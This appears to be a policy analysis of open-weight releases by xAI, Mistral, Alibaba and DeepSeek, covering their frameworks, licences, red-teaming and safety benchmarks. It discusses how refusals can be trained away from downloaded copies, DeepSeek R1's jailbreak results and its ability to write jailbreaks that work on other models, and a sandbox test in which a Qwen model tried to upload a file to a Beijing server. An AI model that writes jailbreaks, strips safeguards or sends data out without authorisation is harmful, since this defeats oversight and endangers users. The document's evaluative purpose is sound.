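SB 53 did make it riskier for xAI to keep a numerical limit in its framework. From January 2026, xAI could be fined each time it broke that framework, and a violation would have been easy to prove if a model lied in 51% of MASK cases. Six months later, the limit was gone. xAI has not said why it removed the limit, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, part of which xAI has signed, was clearly another influence on the new version, which largely uses the Code's vocabulary. Still, SB 53 gives companies a reason to make vaguer commitments, because it penalizes them for breaking the ones they make.

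### The June 2026 safeguards on a downloaded copy

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, is broader than the earlier versions. It adds large-scale manipulation as a risk and takes hacking more seriously. In 2025 xAI relied on trained refusals to prevent cyberattacks, because outside tests had found its models less skilled than a human professional. It now writes that frontier models working as agents can give attackers "meaningful uplift".

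Under the new version, xAI will also make a model available only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must evaluate models before releasing them "for public use", which surely includes publishing weights. But xAI does not define an acceptable risk. It refers to "risk tiers" for each category without setting them out, and it leaves the final decision to an overall judgment. It also promises safeguards that take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", which would be a natural place for a rule on open weights, but it gives no further detail.

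Most of the safeguards it does describe depend on xAI running the model:

| Measure in the June 2026 framework | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Present at first, but users can remove it |
| System prompts | The user writes their own, or none |
| Filters for questions about weapons | Absent unless the user adds them |
| Full abilities only for trusted parties | Everyone gets the full model |
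| Revoking a user's account | There is no account |
| Temporarily shutting the system down | Stops only xAI's own servers |
| Encrypting the weights | No use once they are public |

In July 2025 the hosted Grok praised Hitler, and xAI responded partly by removing an instruction to be "politically incorrect" from its system prompt. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* mentioned such earlier lapses when xAI released the Grok 2 weights a month later. xAI could correct the hosted chatbot within days because it controlled the system prompt, but anyone running Grok 2 themselves can add the same instruction or a more harmful one.

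xAI can still do some monitoring after it publishes a model. It lists software repositories, known malware and public forums among the places it may watch for misuse, and it could also look there for signs of a downloaded Grok. If it found a hacking tool built on Grok 2, it could report the tool to the authorities and revoke the maker's licence, but the tool would keep working.

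## Mistral: open and restricted releases from a European developer

Mistral releases the weights of newer and stronger models than xAI does. On 29 October 2026, the Paris company published the weights of Mistral Large 4, its most capable model, 23 days after opening a public preview. Since 2023, Mistral has moved back and forth between free licences, restricted licences and hosting, and the need to earn money explains those moves much better than concern about danger does. Large 4 is a partial exception, because Mistral asked security companies and governments to test it before releasing the weights.

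### Three years of changing terms

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in April 2023. That September, it released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 license. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*, the company distributed the model partly through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server, and released the larger Mixtral 8x7B in December by posting a BitTorrent link on Twitter.

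Mistral tightened its licence terms in 2024. It published the weights of Codestral, a coding model, for research and testing only, and sold commercial licences on request. Mistral Large 2 followed in July. Willison pointed out in *Mistral Large 2* that the model's licence allowed only research and non-commercial use, while businesses could pay for the API.

| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
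| Mistral 7B and the Mixtral models | September 2023 to April 2024 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Codestral | May 2024 | Weights for research and testing |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Weights for research and non-commercial use |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | No public weights |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Magistral Medium | June 2025 | Hosted |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
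| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Weights under a modified MIT licence |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Public weights; Mistral planned a custom licence |

Mistral was slow to settle the terms for Large 4. Three days after the preview opened, the French site Le Recul noticed that the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times while Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) contrasted this with the previous Large model, which anyone could use under Apache 2.0.

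### Revenue explains the restrictions

Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the coding model Devstral 2, gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies above that limit, such as big banks, have to negotiate with Mistral to use the model. Because the restriction is based on revenue, small criminal groups still qualify for free use.

The research licences don't look like safety measures either. They let anyone download the weights and only forbid most people from making money with them, which is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack. Mistral's *Model weights*, a 2025 documentation page, ends its list of licences with an invitation to buy a commercial one.

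Medium 3 is a better test, because Mistral actually withheld it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and its *Mistral Medium 3* gives the model 133. Open-weight models that Meta and Alibaba had released in April 2025 scored 132. Withholding Medium 3 therefore did almost nothing to keep a model of that strength from people who wanted to misuse one, though it kept customers paying.

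Mistral's reasons are more ambiguous in the case of Magistral, its reasoning model. It published the weights of the small version and hosted the medium one, which could reflect caution or a wish to sell API access.

### Three weeks of testing before Large 4

When Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on 6 October, it promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It said that until then, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would "red-team" the model, or probe it as an adversary would. They would get a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

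That is an improvement on xAI's release of Grok 2, which came with no reported safety tests. Testing a version with fewer restrictions also makes sense for a model that people will download.

Mistral set the release date before it had the testers' results. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave the planned date as 27 October, and Mistral released the weights two days later. Mistral could have postponed the release if the testers had found something alarming, but it did not say what findings would have led it to do so.

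Mistral also kept training the model for three more weeks during the testing period. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested the preview in the first week tested a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published. Some testers may have received later versions, but a release rule would still need to require a final check of the exact weights that go online.

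Mistral mostly highlighted how useful the testers found Large 4 in its post announcing the weights. It described work with security vendors on reproducing and patching software flaws, and quoted the consulting firm Booz Allen on how well the model finds them. This is good evidence that defenders will want the model, but it doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker.

The post's one safety figure is that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests drawn from three public test sets, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is a good result for the model as Mistral supplies it, but it provides little evidence about a copy whose owner has trained the refusals away, and none about requests involving pathogens or chemical weapons.

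Large 4 also solved 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for which xAI's 2025 draft framework gave an example limit of 30%. That limit would be a poor rule today, but outsiders could at least compare a model's result with it, and Mistral has not offered a limit of its own.

### Safety as the user's job

Mistral says in its 2025 documentation that its open models are "not tuned for safety", because it wants users to choose moderation that suits their own purposes. It directs anyone who wants a safer model to a tutorial on adding guardrails.

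A decent argument for this is that a crime novelist and a company making a homework helper need different filters, and Mistral can't foresee every use. The argument fails when the user intends harm, since a person who wants help with a weapon will skip the tutorial. Mistral now advertises Large 4's built-in guardrails, so it seems to have moved away from this position.

Mistral's documentation for its other recent models is thin. Mistral (2026) describes Medium 3.5 in a short card that lists features and the licence but reports no tests for weapons, hacking or autonomy (the ability to pursue a goal for long periods without human help). Mistral's card for Small 4 covers the model's abilities, recommended settings and intended uses. The chipmaker NVIDIA also offers Small 4, and its *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* tells companies that build on the model to test it further with their own data before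 deploying it.

A hospital can follow that advice by checking whether the model gives bad answers about drug doses and adding a filter if it does. But it can't protect the public from someone who misuses another copy of the model. Only the developer can test for that kind of misuse before the weights are public, so it can't sensibly leave that testing to its customers.

Mistral has publicly pledged, in *Child abuse prevention*, to build protections against child sexual abuse into how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. It could make a similar pledge about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

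### What independent tests found

Two independent assessments of Mistral give very different impressions.

The first is a chatbot safety test by MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. It gives a model prompts from several categories of hazard, including weapons of mass destruction, and compares its share of unsafe answers with that of reference models. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 1.0 En Us Official Default* rated Mistral Large 2402, a hosted model from February 2024, "Very Good", the second-best of five grades. A model can give unsafe answers to as many as 12.2% of prompts in the weapons category and still earn that grade there.

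The second, from the Future of Life Institute, is much harsher. Its seven reviewers gave Mistral 0.33 out of 4.3, an overall F and the lowest score of the nine companies. Mistral got an F in five of the six areas, including risk assessment, and a D-minus for sharing information. The reviewers also told it to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks and accused its leaders of downplaying, and sometimes dismissing, the risks of frontier AI.

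The two results can both be right, because MLCommons measured how one old model answered prompts, while the institute graded the whole company, including its governance and public statements. Not returning the institute's survey may also have lowered Mistral's score. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, so it could not give Mistral credit for testing Large 4 in October. Neither assessment shows what Large 4 can do once someone removes its refusals.

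### Is there a private framework?

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had published no safety framework by June 2026. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's class for the most capable models. Mistral could therefore have given a framework privately to the European Commission's AI Office, but no public record shows that it has done so.

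Mistral's own register suggests that it saw no need to file one for its earlier models. The register labels both Large 3 and Medium 3.5 "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk.

Large 4 is probably close to or over the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, which is 10^25 operations in training. Mistral says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen reports that training took roughly two months. If each chip ran for 60 days at a fifth of its rated speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the total would be 3,800 × 5.2 million seconds × 5 × 10^14, or about 10^25. This estimate is rough. The true figure could be lower if the chips sat idle for part of the time, but large training runs often do better than a fifth of rated speed.

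Mistral has an interest in where that line falls. In its white paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral asks the EU to define the systemic-risk thresholds and make it easier to comply with EU digital laws. Clearer thresholds would help regulators as well as developers. Mistral promised in Seoul to define its own thresholds, and it could do so without waiting for the EU.

### How far Mistral's reasons go

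Mistral's most practical argument for open weights is that nobody can take them away from a customer. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, says that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in regulated industries. Customers can lose access to closed models, as happened in June 2026, when a US export-control order forced Anthropic to shut customers out of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. With public weights, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access".

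That is true of attackers as well. For a more dangerous model, the continuity argument would justify giving a bank or a hospital its own copy under contract, but not posting the weights for everyone. Mistral already has experience with private deployment. In an August post, Mistral (2026) wrote that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Private copies can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA did, so limiting release to contracted customers would reduce the risk without removing it.

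The second reason is European independence. In the white paper, chief executive Arthur Mensch warns that reliance on foreign technology leaves Europe exposed to surveillance and economic decline. According to the paper, more than 80% of Europe's digital infrastructure depends on providers outside the EU. These are good reasons for Europe to have a strong AI company, and Mistral would benefit if governments agreed, but they are weaker reasons to publish weights. A European company hosting its models on European servers would also reduce dependence on the US, and governments that wanted more security could hold private copies. Publishing a dangerous model would give the same independence to everyone else, including Europe's adversaries.

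Mistral's argument about cyber defence is the strongest, because it directly concerns a dangerous ability. To fix a software flaw, a defender often has to prove it is real, which can look just like preparing an attack. Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test of reproducing and patching real flaws because they refuse the task. Nolan reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models but switched to an open model from Z.ai because Anthropic's refused much of the work.

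Defenders need models that will help them, but whether everyone needs the same models depends on who gains more from them, attackers or defenders. If a model finds flaws faster than companies can install fixes, attackers may gain more, at least for a while. Mistral showed another way to help defenders in October, when it gave vetted partners a less restricted version while the weights were still private. It could keep a more dangerous model at that stage for months. The argument also doesn't apply to biology, because nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in a week.

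Finally, Mistral says open weights let customers "see inside a model". This is a version of the old argument that open-source software benefits from having many people look for faults in the code. The argument works less well for AI, partly because outsiders may not know what a model was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about the data behind Large 3, so outsiders can study only the model's behavior. Another reason is that software projects can send out a fix when someone finds a bug, whereas people who have downloaded a model may never replace it.

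Stock himself gave a reason to doubt that having the weights is enough. He warned that someone could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets, and questioned whether businesses can trust Chinese open models. Yet those models' weights are just as open to inspection as Mistral's. Mistral's own platform offers GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though Mistral has some control over where data goes because it runs them on its own servers. For a more dangerous model, the value of scrutiny would justify giving researchers early access to the weights, while there is still time to act on what they find.

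### Does Mistral trail far enough behind?

The best defence of Mistral's releases is that its models add little risk because others are already ahead. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Large 4's 41% is well short of the 60.9% that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored. More importantly for marginal risk, Large 4 is only about level with other models that people can download:

| Test | Large 4 | Best other open-weight model in Mistral's comparison |
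|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code good enough to accept into a project) | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| CyberGym-E2E (finding, reproducing and patching flaws) | 79% | 79% (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

Stock called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular", but Mistral's own chart puts it third on the Cyber Index, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. His claim made the release look more dangerous than it was. Mistral also said in October that Large 4 led open models from outside China "by a wide margin" in cybersecurity. That lead matters to a bank that avoids Chinese software, but not to a hacker who is willing to download DeepSeek.

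The defence works fairly well for Large 4 and hacking. It is weaker for biology, because Mistral's coding and hacking scores give no basis for a comparison there. Like other relative rules, it also allows capabilities to rise in small steps. Large 4 beat GLM-5.3 by one point on Terminal-Bench, and the next developer can now cite Large 4 when it releases a slightly better model.

Mistral also cannot assume that its models will keep trailing others. Large 4 gained 13 points on that test in three weeks, and Mistral says it sees "no signs of saturation". Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, told Franzen that still larger models are coming. If one of them were well ahead of every other downloadable model, this defence would become a reason to withhold it. Mistral has not said whether it would withhold such a model.

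## Alibaba: open Qwen models and closed flagships

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, publishes the weights of most of its Qwen models but usually keeps the strongest ones on its own servers. It has not explained how it chooses which models to withhold, but its choices seem motivated more by commercial interests than by caution. In August 2026 it published a flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters, and in November it withheld the next one, which was the same size.

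### Which Qwen models people can download

Alibaba released the first Qwen3 models in April 2025 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, all under Apache 2.0. The smallest can run on a phone, while the largest needs a server. Later that year, Alibaba added Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion parameters, and kept its weights closed. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reported that Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles images.

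The 2026 models mostly followed the same pattern:

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Public |
| Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Public, under Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Public |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Public, under a custom licence |
| Qwen4-Max (November) | Closed |

When Qwen3.7-Max came out, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described a "shift from open to closed models". Alibaba then opened Qwen3.8-Max. It launched the hosted version on 3 August, and Quartz (2026) reported that it planned to publish the weights the following week. That is a far shorter delay than the year xAI took with Grok 2.

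The public version of Qwen3.8-Max can do less than the hosted version. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it handles only text and cannot take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Its licence resembles the MIT licence but requires very large users to credit the model. Companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model for others, or from coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence.

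Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November 2026, without public weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted it with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the only Max model that Alibaba had ever opened. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed was therefore a return to the company's usual practice for Max models.

### What Alibaba has said about the choice

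Alibaba has said very little. Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a detailed Korean account of the launch post, found no mention of publishing Qwen4-Max's weights. In the post's last paragraph, Alibaba promised smaller open models trained with the same generation of methods. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that these would be small and medium-sized, and Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) noted that Alibaba had set no date.

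"Smaller models will be open" is a plan for one family of models. It does not state how small a model must be, or what would make a small model too dangerous to publish. Size can't have been the rule in the past either, because Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters. (Qwen4-Max actually uses fewer of them at a time, 71 billion against 95 billion.)

The commercial explanation comes from reporters. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* argues that open weights win over developers and bring their work to Alibaba Cloud, which can charge for computing regardless of the model's price. The licence for Qwen3.8-Max supports this inference, because the businesses that need a separate licence are large hosts and makers of coding assistants, the ones most likely to take customers from Alibaba.

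The same reasoning explains why Alibaba would close Qwen4-Max. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for the model. If the weights were public, other cloud companies could offer it for less. Alibaba can attract developers with the smaller models anyway.

Government pressure is another possible reason, since there have been proposals in China to restrict exports of advanced AI. But the flagship's launch post doesn't mention its weights, so it can't confirm this or any other explanation.

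### Was Qwen4-Max too dangerous to publish?

Alibaba discussed safety at the launch, so caution could have been a reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Stan reports that, for training, the company kept data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

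Alibaba's own test results make it harder to believe that it withheld Qwen4-Max because of danger, since a company with that motive would normally have found some. According to Radar Digital, Alibaba told Reuters that internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

The two may both be true if Alibaba tested only the hosted version, with its safeguards working, and still worried about downloaded copies. Alibaba has not said that it tested a version with the refusals removed, so outsiders can't tell.

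The one safety score that Alibaba gave Reuters was for secure code generation, where Qwen4-Max got 14.7%, up from 8% for its predecessor. Such tests normally check whether the code a model writes has security holes, which matters to a company that uses the code. The score does not help much in judging whether the model is good at breaking into other people's systems, because a model could write very secure code and still be good at that.

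Withholding Qwen4-Max also did little to limit the abilities attackers could download, because a better coding agent was already available. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had already published the weights of K3.1's Pro version. Coding skill is only a rough guide to hacking skill, however, and no guide to skill in biology.

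Removing the attack data is the most interesting measure, because this kind of safeguard holds up best once a model's weights are published. But Alibaba has announced it for a model whose weights nobody can download. If Alibaba trains the smaller Qwen4 models on the same filtered data, their users will benefit too. It has promised to use the same generation of training methods for them, which may or may not include the filtering.

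### What Alibaba reports about testing

There is little public evidence about the safety of the Qwen models that people can download. Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report includes "alignment" tests, but these measure how well the model follows instructions and writes. The report gives no results for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues found that it also omits tests of deliberately altered versions of the model. Alibaba had published no safety framework by June 2026, so there was no stated limit to compare such results with.

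Other Chinese developers are similar. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found:

| Public safety evidence | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
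| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures cover all nine companies, so they can't be used to judge Alibaba alone. They also include small and specialised models, for which nobody would expect a bioweapons test. The companies may have run tests privately, but only nine releases came with a result that an outsider could have read before deciding whether to use the model.

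### Qwen3Guard, a filter that users can leave out

Unlike most of the other developers, Alibaba has published a family of models designed only to detect harmful text. The family, Qwen3Guard, comes in three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters), each with two versions.

The generative version reads a whole request or answer and writes a short verdict. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, the verdict has up to three parts: a safety label, a category of harm such as violent acts, and, for answers, whether the model refused.

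The stream version labels the main model's partial answer after each new token, based on all the text so far, so a host can stop a dangerous reply before it is finished. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that this version is only slightly less accurate than the generative one.

Both versions label text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Text is controversial if its safety depends on the setting or on the host's policy. For example, a medical service may want to answer a question about dangerous drug doses that a homework app should block. Both can use the same filter and decide how to treat controversial text. *PGuard* (2026), which compared several such filters, ran Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that treats controversial text as unsafe.

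Qwen3Guard is useful to small companies, which could not have built such a filter themselves. But it is what *PGuard* calls an external guardrail. Qwen3 works without it, and the two are separate downloads, so anyone who doesn't want a filter can leave it out.

The technical report also describes using Qwen3Guard during training to grade the main model's answers, so that the main model learns to give answers that get better grades. According to the report, this made the model substantially safer while keeping it helpful. This use comes closer to protecting a published model, because every copy includes the learned behaviour, and removing it takes more skill and effort than leaving out a filter.

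### Cohere's test of an open Qwen model

Alibaba presented Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 125 billion parameters that Willison tried on a small desktop machine, as an early preview of the Qwen4 design. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran the model in a sandbox and saw it try to upload a file to a server in Beijing. The sandbox blocked the connection. According to Radar Digital's *Cohere reports Alibaba's Qwen AI attempted to send data* (2026), the behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 evaluations and its origin is unknown.

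Cohere's Nick Frosst warned more broadly that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", as quoted in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). That is a broad claim to base on such a rare event in one model. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells models to businesses that might otherwise use Qwen. The test did not show that anyone at Alibaba intended the behaviour. A model trained on a lot of code written for Alibaba's cloud could plausibly reproduce an upload command by accident.

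The finding is more useful as a lesson about testing. If a model does something once in 100,000 runs, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. A company that gives the model a million tasks a day could see the behaviour up to ten times daily. No developer can catch every fault this rare before release. Alibaba could block such uploads on its hosted version, but people who run a downloaded copy have to learn of the problem and then restrict the model's internet access themselves.

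### One release, many descendants

Other developers build on Qwen models, so Alibaba's decisions affect much more than its own products. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, notes that many Chinese developers initially built on Llama, from the American company Meta. DeepSeek, a direct competitor of Alibaba, has since used Qwen models as the base for smaller versions of its R1.

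Developers also often build AI safety tools on Qwen models. Besides Qwen's own filters, *PGuard*'s comparison includes SCM-7B and PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which are both built on Qwen.

In September 2025 Alibaba counted more than 600 million downloads of its open models and more than 170,000 derivatives, which are models other people made from them. These figures are the company's own and are over a year old. One user can download a model many times, and many derivatives are compressed copies or abandoned experiments that hardly anyone runs. But if even one in a hundred derivatives were in serious use, that would be more than 1,700 models.

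A derivative usually keeps most of the original model's knowledge. Suppose Alibaba publishes a model with considerable knowledge of how to attack computer networks. One developer adapts it for customer service and another for translation, neither thinking about hacking. Both derivatives still contain that knowledge, and the adaptation may have weakened their refusals to share it. Alibaba can publish a corrected version, but every maker of a derivative would have to notice it, adapt it again and persuade their own users to switch.

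This makes safety work before publication unusually valuable. If Alibaba removes dangerous material from the training data of one base model, the people who build on that model don't have to repeat the work. It also suggests that Alibaba would be wrong to save its most careful safety work for the flagships, because far more people will build on the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models than will ever be able to alter Qwen4-Max. Alibaba has not said what tests those smaller models must pass before it publishes them.

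## DeepSeek: open reasoning models and a later safety report

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, publishes the weights of its flagship models, while Alibaba usually keeps its strongest model on its own servers. DeepSeek has also published a detailed safety report, which is much rarer among developers of open weights. The report covers R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, and includes some very unflattering results. But it came out eight months after the weights, and its best scores depend on a filter that people who download R1 don't get.

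### How DeepSeek trained R1

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can check its steps and try another approach when one fails. OpenAI's o1 was the best-known example when R1 appeared, but OpenAI offered it only as a hosted model and hid most of its working from users.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had released in December 2024. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to each maths or coding question, and a program checked which were right. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, using this formula:

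advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. (This example leaves out a second reward for correct formatting.) R1-Zero's training included no demonstrations of how to reason, but its score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

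R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added example conversations and further rounds of training, including a reward for harmless answers. A separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, assigned this reward. DeepSeek applied its rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with such rewards could lead the model to exploit their flaws.

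The reasoning training cost about $294,000 at rental prices, on top of the cost of V3. (The size of this addition also matters under EU law.)

### Why DeepSeek published it

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, along with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek says it published the smaller models to provide "broader access to powerful AI at a lower energy cost" and to help researchers understand how models reason at length.

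Liang had explained the company's general attitude to openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that secrecy gives only a brief lead, that a company loses little by publishing its research, and that the respect it earns helps attract talented staff.

I find these reasons believable. R1 let researchers study the full working of a strong reasoning model, which OpenAI did not allow with o1. But these reasons, like other developers' commercial motives, don't depend on how dangerous the model is.

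DeepSeek could have argued that releasing R1 posed little marginal risk. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, almost the same as o1's 79.2%, so it added little to what people could already do with a hosted model. But it was a big improvement, at least in mathematics, over DeepSeek's previous best open model, V3, which scored 39.2%. Whether that made R1 more dangerous depends on its skill in areas such as biology and hacking, for which DeepSeek gave no comparison.

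### What the first paper left out

The January version of the R1 paper described the harmlessness training but reported no safety test results. It mentioned safety mainly to explain why R1 scored lower than V3 on a Chinese quiz of factual knowledge, 63.7% against 68%. R1 lost points because it refused some of the questions.

This was a striking omission, because only a month earlier DeepSeek had signed the Chinese safety commitments.

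Robust Intelligence, part of Cisco, and the University of Pennsylvania soon tested R1 on 50 harmful prompts. According to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 blocked none of them. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but a model with reasonably robust refusals should have blocked at least a few.

In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reported some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, which suggests that the reasoning training had weakened the model's refusals. The study also found that R1 could write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and that these worked on R1 itself and on small open models from Google and Meta. A developer that tests only its own model's answers can easily miss this kind of risk, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon could still help someone get the explanation from another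 model.

### The safety report of September 2025

*Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2025 with a long safety report. Peer review probably contributed to the report, since referees can ask for missing tests before they approve a paper.

The tests in the report can't have informed the decision to publish R1. DeepSeek took many of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, and one of the rival models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out a month after R1.

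Guo and colleagues first compare R1 with other models on six public benchmarks. A higher score means a safer model, and the figures in brackets are for R1 without DeepSeek's filter.

| Benchmark | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests (self-harm, scams, child abuse and other basic hazards) | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 96.6% | 95.1% | 97.3% | 92.1% |
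| Anthropic Red Team (hostile prompts written by people) | 96.2% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| XSTest (harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful) | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer (requests a model should refuse) | 94.8% | 90.6% | 86.2% | 95.9% |
| HarmBench (a broad set of harmful requests) | 89.3% (35.0%) | 72.7% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| Average | 95.0% (85.9%) | 92.2% | 93.6% | 94.6% |

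With the filter, R1 has a higher average than all three American models, but without it, R1 has the lowest average in the comparison. The whole difference between R1's two averages comes from HarmBench, the only one of the six benchmarks for which DeepSeek gives a separate score without the filter.

DeepSeek blames the low HarmBench score on copyright. For example, R1 will write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which the benchmark counts as unsafe. This is a fair point, since few people would withhold a model for quoting song lyrics, but it can't explain most of the result. Only 100 of HarmBench's 400 text prompts concern copyright. If DeepSeek used all 400, a score of 35% means about 260 unsafe answers, at least 160 of which were unrelated to copyright.

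R1 often worked through harmful material in its written reasoning before giving an acceptable answer. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and graded only the final answer, the unfiltered safety score rose from 35% to 58%. A company that hosts R1 can hide the reasoning from its customers, but anyone who runs the model themselves can read all of it.

### How the filter works

DeepSeek calls the filter its "risk control system". It has two steps:

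1. A program compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in dangerous or sensitive conversations.
2. If a keyword matches, the system sends the conversation to V3 with a list of 11 rules. V3 judges whether R1's answer breaks any of them, and the system decides from that whether to withdraw the answer.

DeepSeek's rules forbid help with weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking. They also require answers to comply with local policies and forbid glorifying "counter-mainstream culture", so DeepSeek's idea of a safe answer is partly political. A host in another country could copy the rules on weapons, biochemicals and hacking and drop the political ones.

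DeepSeek then wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. It used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with the grades more than 95% of the time. Finally, it combined the questions with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, so lower is better.

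| Model | Ordinary questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |

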